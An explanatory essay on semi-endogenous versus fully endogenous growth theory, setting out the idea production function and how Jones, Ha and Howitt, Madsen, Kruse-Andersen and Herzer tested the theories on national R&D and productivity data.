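# Semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth: how the theories are tested, and what automated research does to the tests

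## Two theories of what keeps productivity growing

Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why output per person rises over long periods. In the United States it has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). A large school of economists traces that rise to new ideas, meaning better designs, methods and recipes that people find by doing research. Its members disagree about how much research it takes to keep the rise going. Under semi-endogenous growth theory, research effort has to keep increasing, and since people do the research, the population ultimately has to keep increasing too. Under fully endogenous growth theory, a constant share of resources is enough, whatever happens to the population. ("Endogenous" means that growth results from decisions inside the economy, such as how much firms spend on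 research.)

### From a recipe to an equation

Suppose ten bakers with two ovens bake 1,000 loaves a day. One of them spends a few weeks testing doughs and finds a recipe that needs less time in the oven, so the same bakers and ovens now produce 1,100 loaves a day. Output per combined unit of labour and capital has risen by 10 percent. Economists call this output per unit total factor productivity, written A, and use it to measure the stock of ideas. The weeks of testing are the research input, written X.

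Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once, as bakeries do with a recipe. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) illustrates the consequence with a maker of computer disk drives. The firm uses 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. A second factory with another 100 workers would double output with no further design work. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling every input more than doubles output. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas rather than ideas per person, so a larger population, with more people looking for ideas, can make everyone richer.

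Productivity is an imperfect measure of ideas, because it can fall even when no knowledge is lost. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and Jones attributes the fall to misallocation of labour and capital.

The idea production function links the growth rate of A, written g_A, to research:

g_A = d (X/Q)^λ A^(−β), where Q grows as L^ψ

L is the population, d is a constant that sets the scale, and Q is the number of product lines over which researchers spread their work. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, use a general function of this kind to sort the competing theories, which differ only in the values of the exponents.

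The exponent λ measures how much faster productivity grows when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers today makes productivity grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it grows only 41 percent faster, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

Research difficulty, β, measures how much harder it becomes to raise productivity, A, by a given percentage as A grows. With β = 0, a given team can raise productivity by the same percentage every year indefinitely. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage that the team can achieve, and with β = 3 each doubling cuts it to an eighth. Many papers use φ = 1 − β instead, because φ is the exponent on A in the equation for the absolute amount of new knowledge per year. When β is between 0 and 1, accumulated knowledge lets an engineer produce more new knowledge per year than an equally schooled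 engineer a century ago, but not enough more to keep the percentage growth rate steady.

Product dilution, ψ, determines how strongly the number of product lines rises with population. If ψ = 0, the number of lines does not depend on population. If ψ = 1, doubling the population doubles the number of lines, and the number of researchers per line stays the same.

### Three theories, three growth rates

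Romer's model and the one Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992 both have β = 0 and ψ = 0, so the equation reduces to g_A = d X^λ. If a share s of the population does research, X = sL, so growth depends on the number of researchers. Unlike Romer's model, the 1992 model treats an idea as an improvement that raises the quality of an existing product by a fixed proportion and displaces the old version. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory of "creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

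Romer conceded that with β = 0, unbounded growth in the model "is more like an assumption than a result". Romer considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out, and saw no sign of it in recent history. But if the population grows, the assumption implies that productivity growth accelerates. With λ = 1 and a population that grows 1 percent a year, the growth rate of productivity doubles every 70 years, from 1 percent to 2, then to 4. Productivity growth did not accelerate like this in the twentieth century, as Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*.

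Jones's repair was to let β be greater than zero, with ψ still at 0. The long-run growth rate then follows from a balance. Growing research input pushes g_A up at λ times the growth rate of X, while rising difficulty drags it down at β times g_A. Growth is steady only when the push and the drag are equal:

λ g_X = β g_A

When the share s of people in research is constant, X grows at the population growth rate n, so g_A = λn/β, which does not depend on s. This growth rate is stable because faster productivity growth makes difficulty rise faster than research input, which slows growth, and slower productivity growth has the reverse effect. With n = 1 percent, λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity grows by a third of a percent a year.

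Howitt (1999), in *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, kept β = 0 and removed the acceleration by setting ψ = 1 instead. The idea that a bigger market brings more products, which absorb the extra research, goes back to Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. Research per product line is now sL/L = s, so the growth rate is g_A = d s^λ, which depends on the research share again and no longer on population. Ha and Howitt call this version Schumpeterian, and it is what "fully endogenous" usually means today.

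For β above zero, a single formula covers every degree of dilution. Research per product line grows at (1 − ψ)n, so the balance gives

g_A = λ(1 − ψ)n/β

At β = 0 the formula divides by zero, and the balance condition becomes λ(1 − ψ)n = 0, which no longer contains g_A. If ψ = 1, the condition holds at any growth rate, so the rate has to be found from the original equation, where it depends on s. If the population is growing and ψ is below 1, the condition cannot hold, so there is no steady rate and growth accelerates. If the population is growing and ψ is above 1, research per line shrinks and growth in A falls toward zero.

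Fully endogenous growth thus needs β to be exactly 0 and ψ to be exactly 1, which Jones has called a double knife-edge. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, stressed how much depends on ψ being exactly 1. (In that paper consumers also gain from variety itself, so population growth makes income per person grow faster than g_A, even at ψ = 1.) Ha and Howitt offer a reason why β might be 0. Technology gets more complex, but richer economies give their researchers more equipment, and the advances that make factory workers more effective make researchers more effective too.

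Semi-endogenous theory also depends on an exact condition, that population grows in proportion to its size. Jones replies that populations do grow this way, because cells and people reproduce in proportion to their number, and that nothing comparable makes ideas do so.

### Doubling the research share

The table compares two economies in which productivity and population are both growing at 1 percent a year and λ = 1. The semi-endogenous economy has β = 1 and ψ = 0, and the fully endogenous one has β = 0 and ψ = 1. In both, the share of people doing research then rises permanently from 1 percent to 2 percent. This takes about 1 percent of workers out of production, a one-off loss that the table leaves out. The columns headed "level" give A as a multiple of what it would have been without the change.

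| Years after the change | Semi-endogenous: growth of A | Semi-endogenous: level | Fully endogenous: growth of A | Fully endogenous: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 1.00 | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.83% | 1.10 | 2.00% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.44% | 1.39 | 2.00% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.23% | 1.63 | 2.00% | 2.72 |
| 200 | 1.07% | 1.86 | 2.00% | 7.39 |

Growth doubles immediately in both economies. In the semi-endogenous economy, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back towards 1 percent. Productivity ends up permanently twice as high as it would otherwise have been, which economists call a level effect. In the fully endogenous economy, growth stays at 2 percent and the gap keeps widening, which is a growth effect.

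After ten years the two economies differ by about 1 percent in productivity, which is too little to tell them apart statistically, and the difficulty grows as β gets smaller. Jones calculates how long it takes for half of such a growth spurt to disappear when the long-run rate is 1 percent. It takes 41 years with β = 1, 14 years with β = 3, and 203 years with β = 0.2. The values 3 and 0.2 are Jones's estimates for the whole American economy and for computer chips. The final gain also varies widely, since doubling the share eventually multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), which is 1.26 at β = 3 and 32 at β = 0.2. The knife-edge objection is therefore sound for the infinite future but has less force over a century or two, when a β close to zero would give nearly the same results as the β of zero in fully endogenous theories.

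### The assumption that people limit research

Each of these results depends on how fast X can grow, and in each the number of people limits that growth. Under this fixed-research-input assumption, an economy cannot expand research without limit by investing more of its output in it. Romer adopted the assumption for tractability, holding the population and its total stock of skills constant and letting only skills and existing knowledge produce new designs. Capital, in effect, "does not enter at all", so saving more cannot increase research.

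In Romer's model, the assumption keeps growth steady. If rising output could buy rising X, growth would accelerate even with a constant population. In Jones's model, the assumption is used to replace g_X with n. Without that substitution, the theory implies only that productivity grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input, whatever the source of that input. In Howitt's model, the assumption is used to reduce research per product line to s. If X could grow faster than population while product lines grew only as fast as population, X/Q would rise, and so would growth.

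Some models let firms spend output on research, and the limit holds there too. Ha and Howitt describe versions in which X is research spending divided by A, because a more advanced technology costs more to improve. Output per person rises roughly in line with A, so dividing by A cancels that rise and leaves X growing with the population.

Jones doubts that better training for researchers can get round the limit. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive than an untrained worker by some fixed multiple, and that multiple cannot keep growing from one generation to the next because lives are finite. An economy can, however, keep building machines. Computers and DNA sequencers already do part of the work of research, and if machines could do all of it, output could buy research input and n would no longer determine the growth rate.

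### Policy and a shrinking population

The dispute matters to governments because the two theories disagree about what a research subsidy can achieve. In Howitt's model, a subsidy permanently raises the growth rate, while in Jones's it raises the level of income without changing the long-run growth rate. Ha and Howitt see the central claim of endogenous growth theory, that policies and institutions determine long-run growth, as at stake in the dispute.

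A level effect can still be very large. Jones uses the semi-endogenous model to divide the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into its sources. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points. The rising share of people in research accounts for 0.7, more schooling for 0.5, better allocation of workers and capital for 0.3, and a larger fraction of the population in work for 0.2. All of these except population growth must eventually stop, since schooling is limited by the length of a life and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent. Growth would then fall to 0.3 percent a year. Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it rests on an assumed figure for how strongly income responds to research. The stopping point may be far off. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as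 researchers, and by Jones's figures tripling that number would eventually raise incomes by 44 percent.

Population growth may not last. Between 2015 and 2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, fewer than the two or slightly more needed to keep a population constant. In Jones's model, if the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate forever, productivity rises towards a ceiling. If λ = 1, productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year, and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is twice the starting level for β = 1 and 1.6 times for β = 3. Even for β = 0, as in Romer's equation, it is only 2.7 times.

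In the theory with product dilution, where β = 0 and ψ = 1, growth depends on the share of people in research and not on their number, so productivity keeps growing at the same rate even as the population shrinks. Ha and Howitt explicitly conclude that demography alone causes no slowdown. But this result requires the number of product lines to fall as fast as the population. If firms kept the old lines going, each line would have fewer researchers, and productivity would level off in this theory too.

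## How national data are used to tell the theories apart

No country has doubled its share of researchers once and then held it steady for a century, so economists test the theories on existing records. These are mostly annual American figures since about 1950 on productivity growth, the number of scientists and engineers doing research, and research spending. The tests use the idea production function, g_A = d (X/Q)^λ A^(−β). If productivity growth, g_A, stays roughly constant for decades, the right side must stay roughly constant too. The theories disagree about which terms keep it constant.

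### Research grew fivefold and growth stood still

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person from 1880 to 1929, which assumes growth at a constant rate, and extends the line to 1987. The resulting forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high. Output per person grew by 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 percent a year from 1929 to 1987.

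This steadiness is hard to reconcile with the early endogenous growth models, because many variables that should permanently raise growth in those models increased over the same period. Americans aged 25 and over, for example, averaged 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Jones turned this observation into a test. If a model makes growth depend permanently on some variable, then steady growth implies that either the variable has shown no large and lasting change or other variables have offset its effect by the right amount.

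Jones first applied the test to models in which growth comes from accumulating machines and skills without diminishing returns. In these models, a country that invests a larger share of its output grows faster forever. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in machinery and vehicles rose from just over 4 percent of output to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and from about 3.5 to more than 9 percent in Japan. Over the same period, growth in these countries, if anything, fell. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most.

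The research-based models of Romer and of Aghion and Howitt, in which β and ψ are both 0, fail more badly. The number of American scientists and engineers engaged in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If λ is 1, five times as many researchers should have made American productivity grow five times as fast. But productivity growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it declined in France and Japan. Some other variable might have cancelled out a modest rise in investment, but Jones found it much harder to think of one that would cancel out an exponential rise in research.

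Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit for such a test. Jones replied that the number of researchers rose in each of the four countries, and therefore in their total, and that adding more countries was unlikely to reverse this.

Annual growth rates are noisy, so the estimates are rough. Average American growth in 1880–1929 and in 1950–1987 differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. A fivefold increase in growth, say from 2 percent to 10, is still far outside that interval. A very small λ is harder to rule out, because at λ = 0.1 five times as many researchers would raise growth only from 2 percent to about 2.3. But research would then have too little effect to be the main source of growth.

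Jones's test therefore rules out the combination of β = 0 and ψ = 0, unless λ is tiny. It cannot distinguish between the two ways to fix the model, rising difficulty and product dilution, because both allow steady growth while the number of researchers keeps rising.

### Fifty years of trends

Steady productivity growth requires research input to keep growing at a steady rate in semi-endogenous theory, and research input per product line, X/Q, to stay level in fully endogenous theory. Ha and Howitt (2007) checked both conditions in American data for 1950 to 2000.

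Ha and Howitt measured research input in three ways. Jones's preferred measure is the number of researchers in the G5 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain), since American firms also use foreign ideas. The other two are the number of American researchers and American R&D spending divided by productivity, A. Headcounts for the other four countries begin only in 1965, so for earlier years Ha and Howitt used estimates from Jones (2002), which assume that the ratio of researchers in those countries to researchers in the United States was the same in 1950 as in 1965. They calculated productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of capital, the number of workers and their schooling from output growth.

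The table gives some of their results. The trend is the yearly change in a fitted straight line, as a percentage of the series' average. The p-value is the probability of finding a trend at least that strong by chance if there were no underlying trend.

| Series | Theory that requires it to be flat | Average | Trend per year | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | (observed outcome) | 1.40% | −0.75% | 0.614 |
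| Growth of G5 researchers | Semi-endogenous | 4.73% | −2.87% | below 0.001 |
| Growth of US researchers | Semi-endogenous | 4.20% | −3.08% | 0.012 |
| Growth of US R&D spending divided by A | Semi-endogenous | 3.69% | −4.13% | 0.085 |
| G5 researchers per US worker | Fully endogenous | 1.23% | +1.98% | below 0.001 |
| US researchers per US worker | Fully endogenous | 0.67% | +1.32% | below 0.001 |
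| US R&D spending as a share of GDP | Fully endogenous | 2.43% | +0.40% | 0.160 |

Productivity growth had no trend, and without the first year of data even the small decline vanishes. Meanwhile the growth rate of research labour fell to less than a third of what it had been in the early 1950s. The slowdown was not just a quirk of measurement. The number of American scientists and engineers levelled off at around 3.3 million in the mid-1990s, the college-age population shrank by 21 percent between 1980 and 2000, and undergraduate enrolment in engineering dropped from 441,000 in 1983 to 356,000 in 1996. (These are counts of people, so they leave out any research that computers took over.)

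In semi-endogenous theory, productivity growth always moves towards its balanced rate, λ g_X/β, where g_X is the growth rate of research input. If g_X keeps declining, the balanced rate declines with it, and productivity growth either falls throughout or rises and then falls. US productivity growth instead slowed between 1964 and 1975 and then picked up until 2000, although g_X did not recover.

Fully endogenous theory does better here, but by a smaller margin than Ha and Howitt's summary suggests. Its best evidence is the share of GDP spent on R&D, which stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent in every year from 1957 to 2000. But five of Ha and Howitt's seven measures of research per product line rose significantly, including all four that count people. The fitted line for G5 researchers per American worker roughly triples over the half-century, so with λ = 1 the theory predicts that productivity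 growth should have tripled too. Jones (2002) likewise found that the share of American workers doing R&D rose threefold between 1950 and 1993. The share of workers doing R&D can grow faster than the share of GDP spent on it only if spending per researcher grows more slowly than output per worker. The theory therefore passes the trend test if spending is the right measure of research, but not if headcount is.

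Ha and Howitt conceded that fifty years of data might be too short to test semi-endogenous theory, because it describes a long-run balance that an economy may take decades to reach. Jones interprets the American record as a long transition, in which a rising share of people in research kept growth above its eventual rate. The length of such a transition depends on β. If research and productivity were roughly in balance on average, then λ × 4.73 = β × 1.40, so β is about 3.4 times λ. With λ = 1, half of a small gap between productivity growth and its balanced rate closes in about 15 years, so a slowdown in research that began in the 1950s should have affected productivity growth well before 2000. With λ = 0.15 and β = 0.5, the ratio is about the same, but half the gap takes a century to close. Slow transitions can therefore reconcile the theory with the data only if λ is small, in which case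 adding researchers does little for growth in the short run. At λ = 0.15, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 11 percent.

Ha and Howitt replied that if the delays are that long, the theory's distinctive long-run predictions have little relevance for policy, and nobody can test them with the available data.

### Series that wander together

Many economic series, such as GDP, do not return to a fixed average or a given trend line, and a disturbance in one year permanently changes their level. The Nobel Prize's *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series* recounts how Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 that standard methods of fitting straight lines to data often find strong relationships between unrelated series of this kind. For example, the economist Kevin Hoover notes in Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* that the American federal debt and the number of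 deaths from AIDS were highly correlated between 1981 and 2000.

The simplest series of this kind is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. In the more general series x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + e(t), the term e(t) is the disturbance in year t. If ρ is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one year and a quarter after two, so the series keeps returning to its average. Statisticians call such a series stationary. If ρ is 1, the whole disturbance is permanent, and the series has a unit root. A unit-root test starts from the assumption that ρ = 1 and rejects it only if the data make it implausible. Jones estimated a ρ of about 0.25 for American growth since 1880, far from 1, so a good or bad year has little effect on later growth.

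Two series with unit roots can still move together in the long run. Hoover's illustration is a drunk who staggers down the street while a sober friend follows at a safe distance. Either path alone looks aimless, but the distance between the two people stays within bounds. Granger and Robert Engle called this relation cointegration, which means that some weighted combination of the series is stationary even though the series themselves are not. Ha and Howitt tested for it with Søren Johansen's method, which starts from the assumption that no such combination exists.

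The idea production function determines which series should belong together. In logarithms it reads

ln g_A = ln d + λ (ln X − ln Q) − β ln A

If productivity growth is stationary, then ln X − ln Q − (β/λ) ln A is also stationary. In semi-endogenous theory, the number of product lines Q is constant, so research input X and productivity A must be cointegrated, with X rising by β/λ percent for every 1 percent rise in A. In fully endogenous theory, β is 0 and productivity drops out. ln(X/Q) must then be stationary, so research input and the number of product lines move together one for one.

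Ha and Howitt first confirmed that productivity growth is stationary (p below 0.001), while the level of productivity appears to have a unit root (p = 0.736). They then tested for cointegration between productivity and each of their three measures of research input, and found none. Johansen's test statistic must exceed 13.33 to indicate cointegration even at the lenient 10 percent level, and it was 11.73 for G5 researchers, 10.01 for American researchers and 12.82 for spending. The estimated β/λ was positive, as the theory requires, for American researchers (2.69) and for spending (1.56). For G5 researchers it was −10.8, which makes no sense for two series that both rise. Ha and Howitt attributed the negative value to the procedure estimating a relation that does not exist.

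Ha and Howitt tested fully endogenous theory on all seven measures of research per product line and rejected a unit root each time, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.036. These rejections are stronger evidence than the failure to find cointegration in the tests of semi-endogenous theory. Both kinds of test take a null hypothesis unfavourable to the theory being tested, and with only about fifty annual observations, either can easily miss a relation that exists. Ha and Howitt said themselves that failing to find cointegration does not show that there is none. They repeated the semi-endogenous tests without the years before 1965, then before 1970 and before 1975, in case an early transition had hidden the relation, and the results hardly changed.

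But a ratio can be stationary without being constant. The unit-root test indicated that researchers per worker was stationary even though it climbed significantly for fifty years, which can happen when a ratio is approaching a plateau from below. This only partly supports fully endogenous theory, since productivity growth should have climbed along with the ratio. Later work also disputes the test results. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, warns that unit-root tests with too few lags can wrongly reject a unit root, and Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, finds evidence against fully endogenous theory in American data for 1953 to 2018.

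Ha and Howitt also tested a more general model that leaves both β and ψ free, using nine versions that combined research input and productivity with a measure of the economy's size. Most versions showed clear signs of cointegration, but the estimates fell outside the semi-endogenous range (ψ below 1 and β above 0). Estimates of ψ ran from 1.10 to 2.25, and all nine estimates of β were negative, which would mean that research gets easier as productivity rises.

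The estimates are imprecise, and not all of them are consistent with the fully endogenous values of ψ = 1 and β = 0 either. With R&D spending as research input and productivity-adjusted GDP as the measure of size, ψ is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.19, within one standard error of 1. With G5 researchers and the American workforce, ψ is 2.09 with a standard error of 0.34, more than three standard errors too high. Ha and Howitt nevertheless count the exact values, which Jones calls a double knife-edge, in the theory's favour, because they make it easier to refute than a model with adjustable β and ψ. In their view, the theory has fitted the data no worse than that model.

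### Forecasting the years to 2000

A model may fit past data well only because it has enough adjustable parameters. Ha and Howitt therefore estimated both theories on the early part of the data and compared their forecasts with what came afterwards. They did this for four estimation periods, which all began in 1953 and ended in 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995 respectively.

For each period they chose the values of d, λ and, in the semi-endogenous case, β that brought a simulated path of productivity closest to the actual one. They did this in three ways: with no further conditions, with the average growth rate fixed at its actual value, and with the path forced through the actual figures for the first and last years. They then extended each path to 2000 using the research figures recorded for the later years, which checks the link between research and productivity without requiring a forecast of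 research itself. The semi-endogenous forecasts used the number of G5 researchers, and the fully endogenous ones used the share of GDP spent on R&D.

The typical error (the root mean square error of log productivity) over the twelve forecasts averaged roughly 8.51 percent of the level of productivity for semi-endogenous theory and 4.35 percent for fully endogenous theory. The table averages the three variants for each estimation period.

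| Years used for estimation | Semi-endogenous error | Fully endogenous error |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1980 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| 1953–1985 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 1953–1990 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| 1953–1995 | 9.6 | 4.7 |

Semi-endogenous theory did better in only one of the twelve cases, the unconditional forecast from 1980. Its errors arose because falling growth in research labour led the equation to predict slower productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but productivity growth rose.

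A large part of the semi-endogenous model's forecast error, and so some of the gap between the theories, built up before the forecast began. When Ha and Howitt estimated the model on data up to 1995 without further conditions, its error for the last five years was 11.2. When they made its path pass through the actual figure for 1995, the error fell to 6.8, against 5.5 for the fully endogenous model.

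The forecasts also depend on how research is measured. The share of GDP spent on R&D barely changed, so a forecast based on it comes close to assuming constant growth. A fully endogenous forecast based on researchers per worker would have predicted faster growth, because that ratio rose steadily, but Ha and Howitt did not report one. The data also end in 2000, during a productivity boom that some economists, including Robert Gordon, considered temporary at the time.

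Over the full period from 1953 to 2000, neither theory described productivity much better than a straight line did. The typical errors were 4.4 for the semi-endogenous model, 4.5 for the fully endogenous one and 4.7 for the line. The estimates of research difficulty, β, were also unstable. Without conditions on the path, the best fit had β = 5.9 and λ = 1. When the path had to pass through the actual figures for 1953 and 2000, the best fit had β = 0 and λ = 0.07, values at which the semi-endogenous model is no longer semi-endogenous. Ha and Howitt suggested that the model produced an arch where the data had a dip, so the closest fit was a flat line. The same data are thus compatible with research becoming much harder or not becoming harder at all. Ha and Howitt concluded that none of their tests is decisive, and added that the idea production function might have changed during the period.

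### Leaving out defence and space research

In the 1950s and early 1960s the American government rapidly expanded research on weapons and space flight, and in some years this research made up over half of all American R&D. Economists who study productivity in individual industries commonly leave it out. Weapons and spacecraft have no market prices, so the research's direct effect on productivity is impossible to measure, and its benefits to other industries are hard to detect.

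Leaving out military research changes the trends in favour of semi-endogenous theory. Ha and Howitt estimated the number of civilian researchers by multiplying the total by the civilian share of R&D spending, which assumes that military and civilian researchers cost the same. The growth rate of civilian researchers had only a slight downward trend (p = 0.301), much like productivity growth. Civilian R&D spending as a share of GDP, however, rose steadily, and its fitted line more than doubles between 1953 and 2000. Ha and Howitt acknowledged that semi-endogenous theory would fit the trends better than fully endogenous theory if civilian research were the right measure.

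Their other tests still counted against semi-endogenous theory. They found no cointegration between civilian research and productivity, and the theory's forecast errors were about twice as large as those of fully endogenous theory. The evidence for fully endogenous theory also weakened somewhat. The three measures based on civilian spending passed the unit-root test, with p-values between 0.021 and 0.030, but the two based on civilian researchers failed it, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.82.

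Ha and Howitt preferred to keep defence and space research in the data because they thought official R&D figures were already too narrow, missing much of the innovation in small firms and outside formal laboratories. They also noted that much of the modern computer and aircraft industries grew out of research that the Department of Defense paid for, and that many economists credited computers with most of the productivity growth of the 1980s and 1990s. If defence research in the 1950s helped to produce that growth, its benefits arrived decades later, but the equations in all of these tests link each year's productivity growth to research done at about the same time.

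## Why later national and international tests disagree

Ha and Howitt's case for fully endogenous theory rested on half a century of data from one country. Economists have since run similar tests on other countries and periods, with conflicting results. Herzer reviewed 17 studies that tested the two theories against each other, including Ha and Howitt's. Nine favoured fully endogenous theory and one favoured semi-endogenous theory. Three supported a mixture, with β above 0 and ψ between 0 and 1. Three fitted none of these models, and one found evidence against semi-endogenous theory without supporting its rival. But Herzer found flaws in all 17 that could have biased the count, and Herzer's own tests favoured semi-endogenous theory.

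### The two camps

*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models: testing the knowledge production function* (Madsen, 2008) is one of the most extensive studies supporting fully endogenous theory. It covers 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1965 to 2004, and 14 of them from 1900. Madsen used GDP, employment and trademarks as stand-ins for the number of product lines, Q. Research moved together with these measures, as fully endogenous theory requires, but the evidence that research and productivity moved together was weak.

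The same pattern might not hold in countries that grew in sudden spurts, so Ang and Madsen (2009) tested the theories on China, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan from 1953 to 2006 in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain The Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*. They applied five unit-root tests to each of four measures of research per product line, and 16 of the 20 results indicated a stationary series. Five of seven test statistics showed no cointegration between productivity and research spending.

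Ang and Madsen also tested whether productivity growth over five-year periods depended on the growth of research, as in semi-endogenous theory, or on the level of research per product line. The level had a significant effect by all four measures. Growth in research spending also had a significant effect, but growth in the number of research workers did not (p = 0.11). Fully endogenous theory allows both effects, because a rise in research can speed up growth temporarily on the way to a new steady rate.

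Finally, they estimated the idea production function directly. They counted patent applications as new ideas and built the stock of ideas by adding up past applications, subtracting 15 percent of the stock each year. With research per product line as the input, every estimate of β was within 0.02 of zero, as fully endogenous theory requires. But λ was only 0.025 to 0.075, so doubling research per product line would make the stock of ideas grow 2 to 5 percent faster, for example at 3.1 percent a year instead of 3. The method also partly explains why β was near zero, because when applications grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate, and the two rise in proportion however difficult research is.

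On the other side, Kruse-Andersen tested a general model on American data for 1953 to 2018. If productivity growth is steady, the idea production function can be solved for A:

ln A = constant + (λ/β) ln(X/L) + (λ(1 − ψ)/β) ln L

Productivity should thus move with the share of people in research and the size of the workforce. In fully endogenous theory β is 0, so no such relation exists. Kruse-Andersen tested for a long-run relation between the three, and the results counted against fully endogenous theory. They supported other versions of growth theory, including the semi-endogenous one, and pointed to research getting harder as technology advances. In an earlier version of the paper, Kruse-Andersen forecast that growth in American GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year.

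### What drives the split

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count ideas. Most of the 17 studies used patents, and between 1980 and 2014 the stock of American patent applications grew by 2.8 percent a year. Herzer calculates that if knowledge had grown at the same rate, output per worker should have grown by 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by only 1.6 percent. The growth rate of the patent stock also drifted without returning to an average, while the growth rate of output per worker did return to one, so patent growth can hardly be the long-run cause of output growth.

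Ang and Madsen defend their use of patents by arguing that productivity is a poor measure too. It combines knowledge with efficiency, so two countries with the same knowledge can have very different productivity, and national accounts miss many improvements in quality. These are real defects, but they do not make patents a better measure. Ang and Madsen concede that the quality of patents and the inclination to file them may change over time. Their near-zero β therefore reflects the growth of patenting more than the growth of ideas.

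The research data also have gaps. Ang and Madsen had no research figures on China for 24 of the 54 years they studied, and none on Singapore or Taiwan before 1971. Even for the United States, the publication that Ha and Howitt cite for the number of researchers since 1950 has figures only from 1979, and some years are missing. Economists fill such gaps with estimates. If the estimates drift away from the true numbers, they can hide a real link between research and productivity, and so wrongly count as evidence against semi-endogenous theory.

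Spending figures have a similar weakness. Economists have to adjust them for inflation to compare decades, but no long price series exists for research itself. They use a general price index instead, although researchers' wages may rise faster or slower than other prices. When Herzer measured research by spending adjusted this way, neither theory passed. The share of GDP spent on R&D, which gave Ha and Howitt their best evidence, needs no price index. But if the price of research rises faster than other prices, a constant share of GDP buys less research relative to output.

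The results of unit-root tests also depend on the number of lags. A change in one year often carries over into the next, so the tests include the changes of previous years, or lags, to separate this carryover from a lasting drift. Herzer showed the effect with Jones's series for the share of American workers in research, which roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. With one lag, the number the standard rules select, the test classes the series as stationary, meaning that it keeps returning to its average, but with four lags it does not. A series that tripled without falling back hardly fits that description, so the tests that classed research per worker as stationary deserve little weight.

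Regression errors can also favour either theory. Suppose productivity growth has no trend while the research share keeps rising. The true long-run effect of the share on growth must then be zero, since otherwise growth would rise too, but a regression can still produce a significant estimate. This spurious result favours fully endogenous theory, and it may be more common in data that pool many countries. Regressions of productivity growth on the growth of research can be biased against semi-endogenous theory. In that theory, productivity also grows because it is catching up with the level that current research can support, and leaving this out pushes the estimated effect of research towards zero.

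### A stable research share fits both theories

Even perfect data on the research share could not settle the dispute alone, because a stable share is consistent with both theories. Fully endogenous theory requires a stable share for steady growth, and semi-endogenous theory also implies one once the economy reaches its long-run balance, because research input then grows as fast as the workforce. Many of the tests that Herzer reviewed looked for a stable share and took it as evidence for fully endogenous theory.

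A rising share is more informative. In semi-endogenous theory with ψ = 0, steady growth obeys

g_A = (λ/β) (growth of the research share + growth of the workforce)

so productivity can grow steadily for decades while the share rises, as long as the sum in the brackets stays constant. In fully endogenous theory, a rising share must make growth accelerate. What decides between the theories is therefore whether the level of productivity follows the total amount of research. The table applies this test to an economy with steady productivity growth.

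| Research share | Does productivity follow the amount of research? | Theory that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Yes | Semi-endogenous |
| Stable | No | Fully endogenous |
| Rising | Yes | Semi-endogenous |
| Rising | No | Neither |

By the same logic, a regression that links a higher research share to faster growth does not refute semi-endogenous theory, because a temporary rise in the share also speeds up growth temporarily in that theory.

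### Herzer's estimates

Herzer ran the test with productivity as the measure of ideas and the number of full-time-equivalent researchers as research input, using no filled-in years. The data cover 1981 to 2014, with 34 annual observations for the United States and 500 for 19 other OECD countries. The share of researchers in employment rose in all 20 countries, while productivity growth showed no lasting increase in any of them. None of the six unit-root tests on the American share showed that it was stationary, and neither did the tests on the other countries' shares, whether run with zero, one, two or three lags.

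The number of American researchers was not cointegrated with employment (p-values between 0.53 and 0.72), but it was cointegrated with productivity (p-values between 0.011 and 0.019). The results for the other 19 countries were similar. Herzer concluded that the data reject fully endogenous theory. The results are also evidence against partial dilution (ψ between 0 and 1), under which the size of the workforce should affect productivity separately from the number of researchers.

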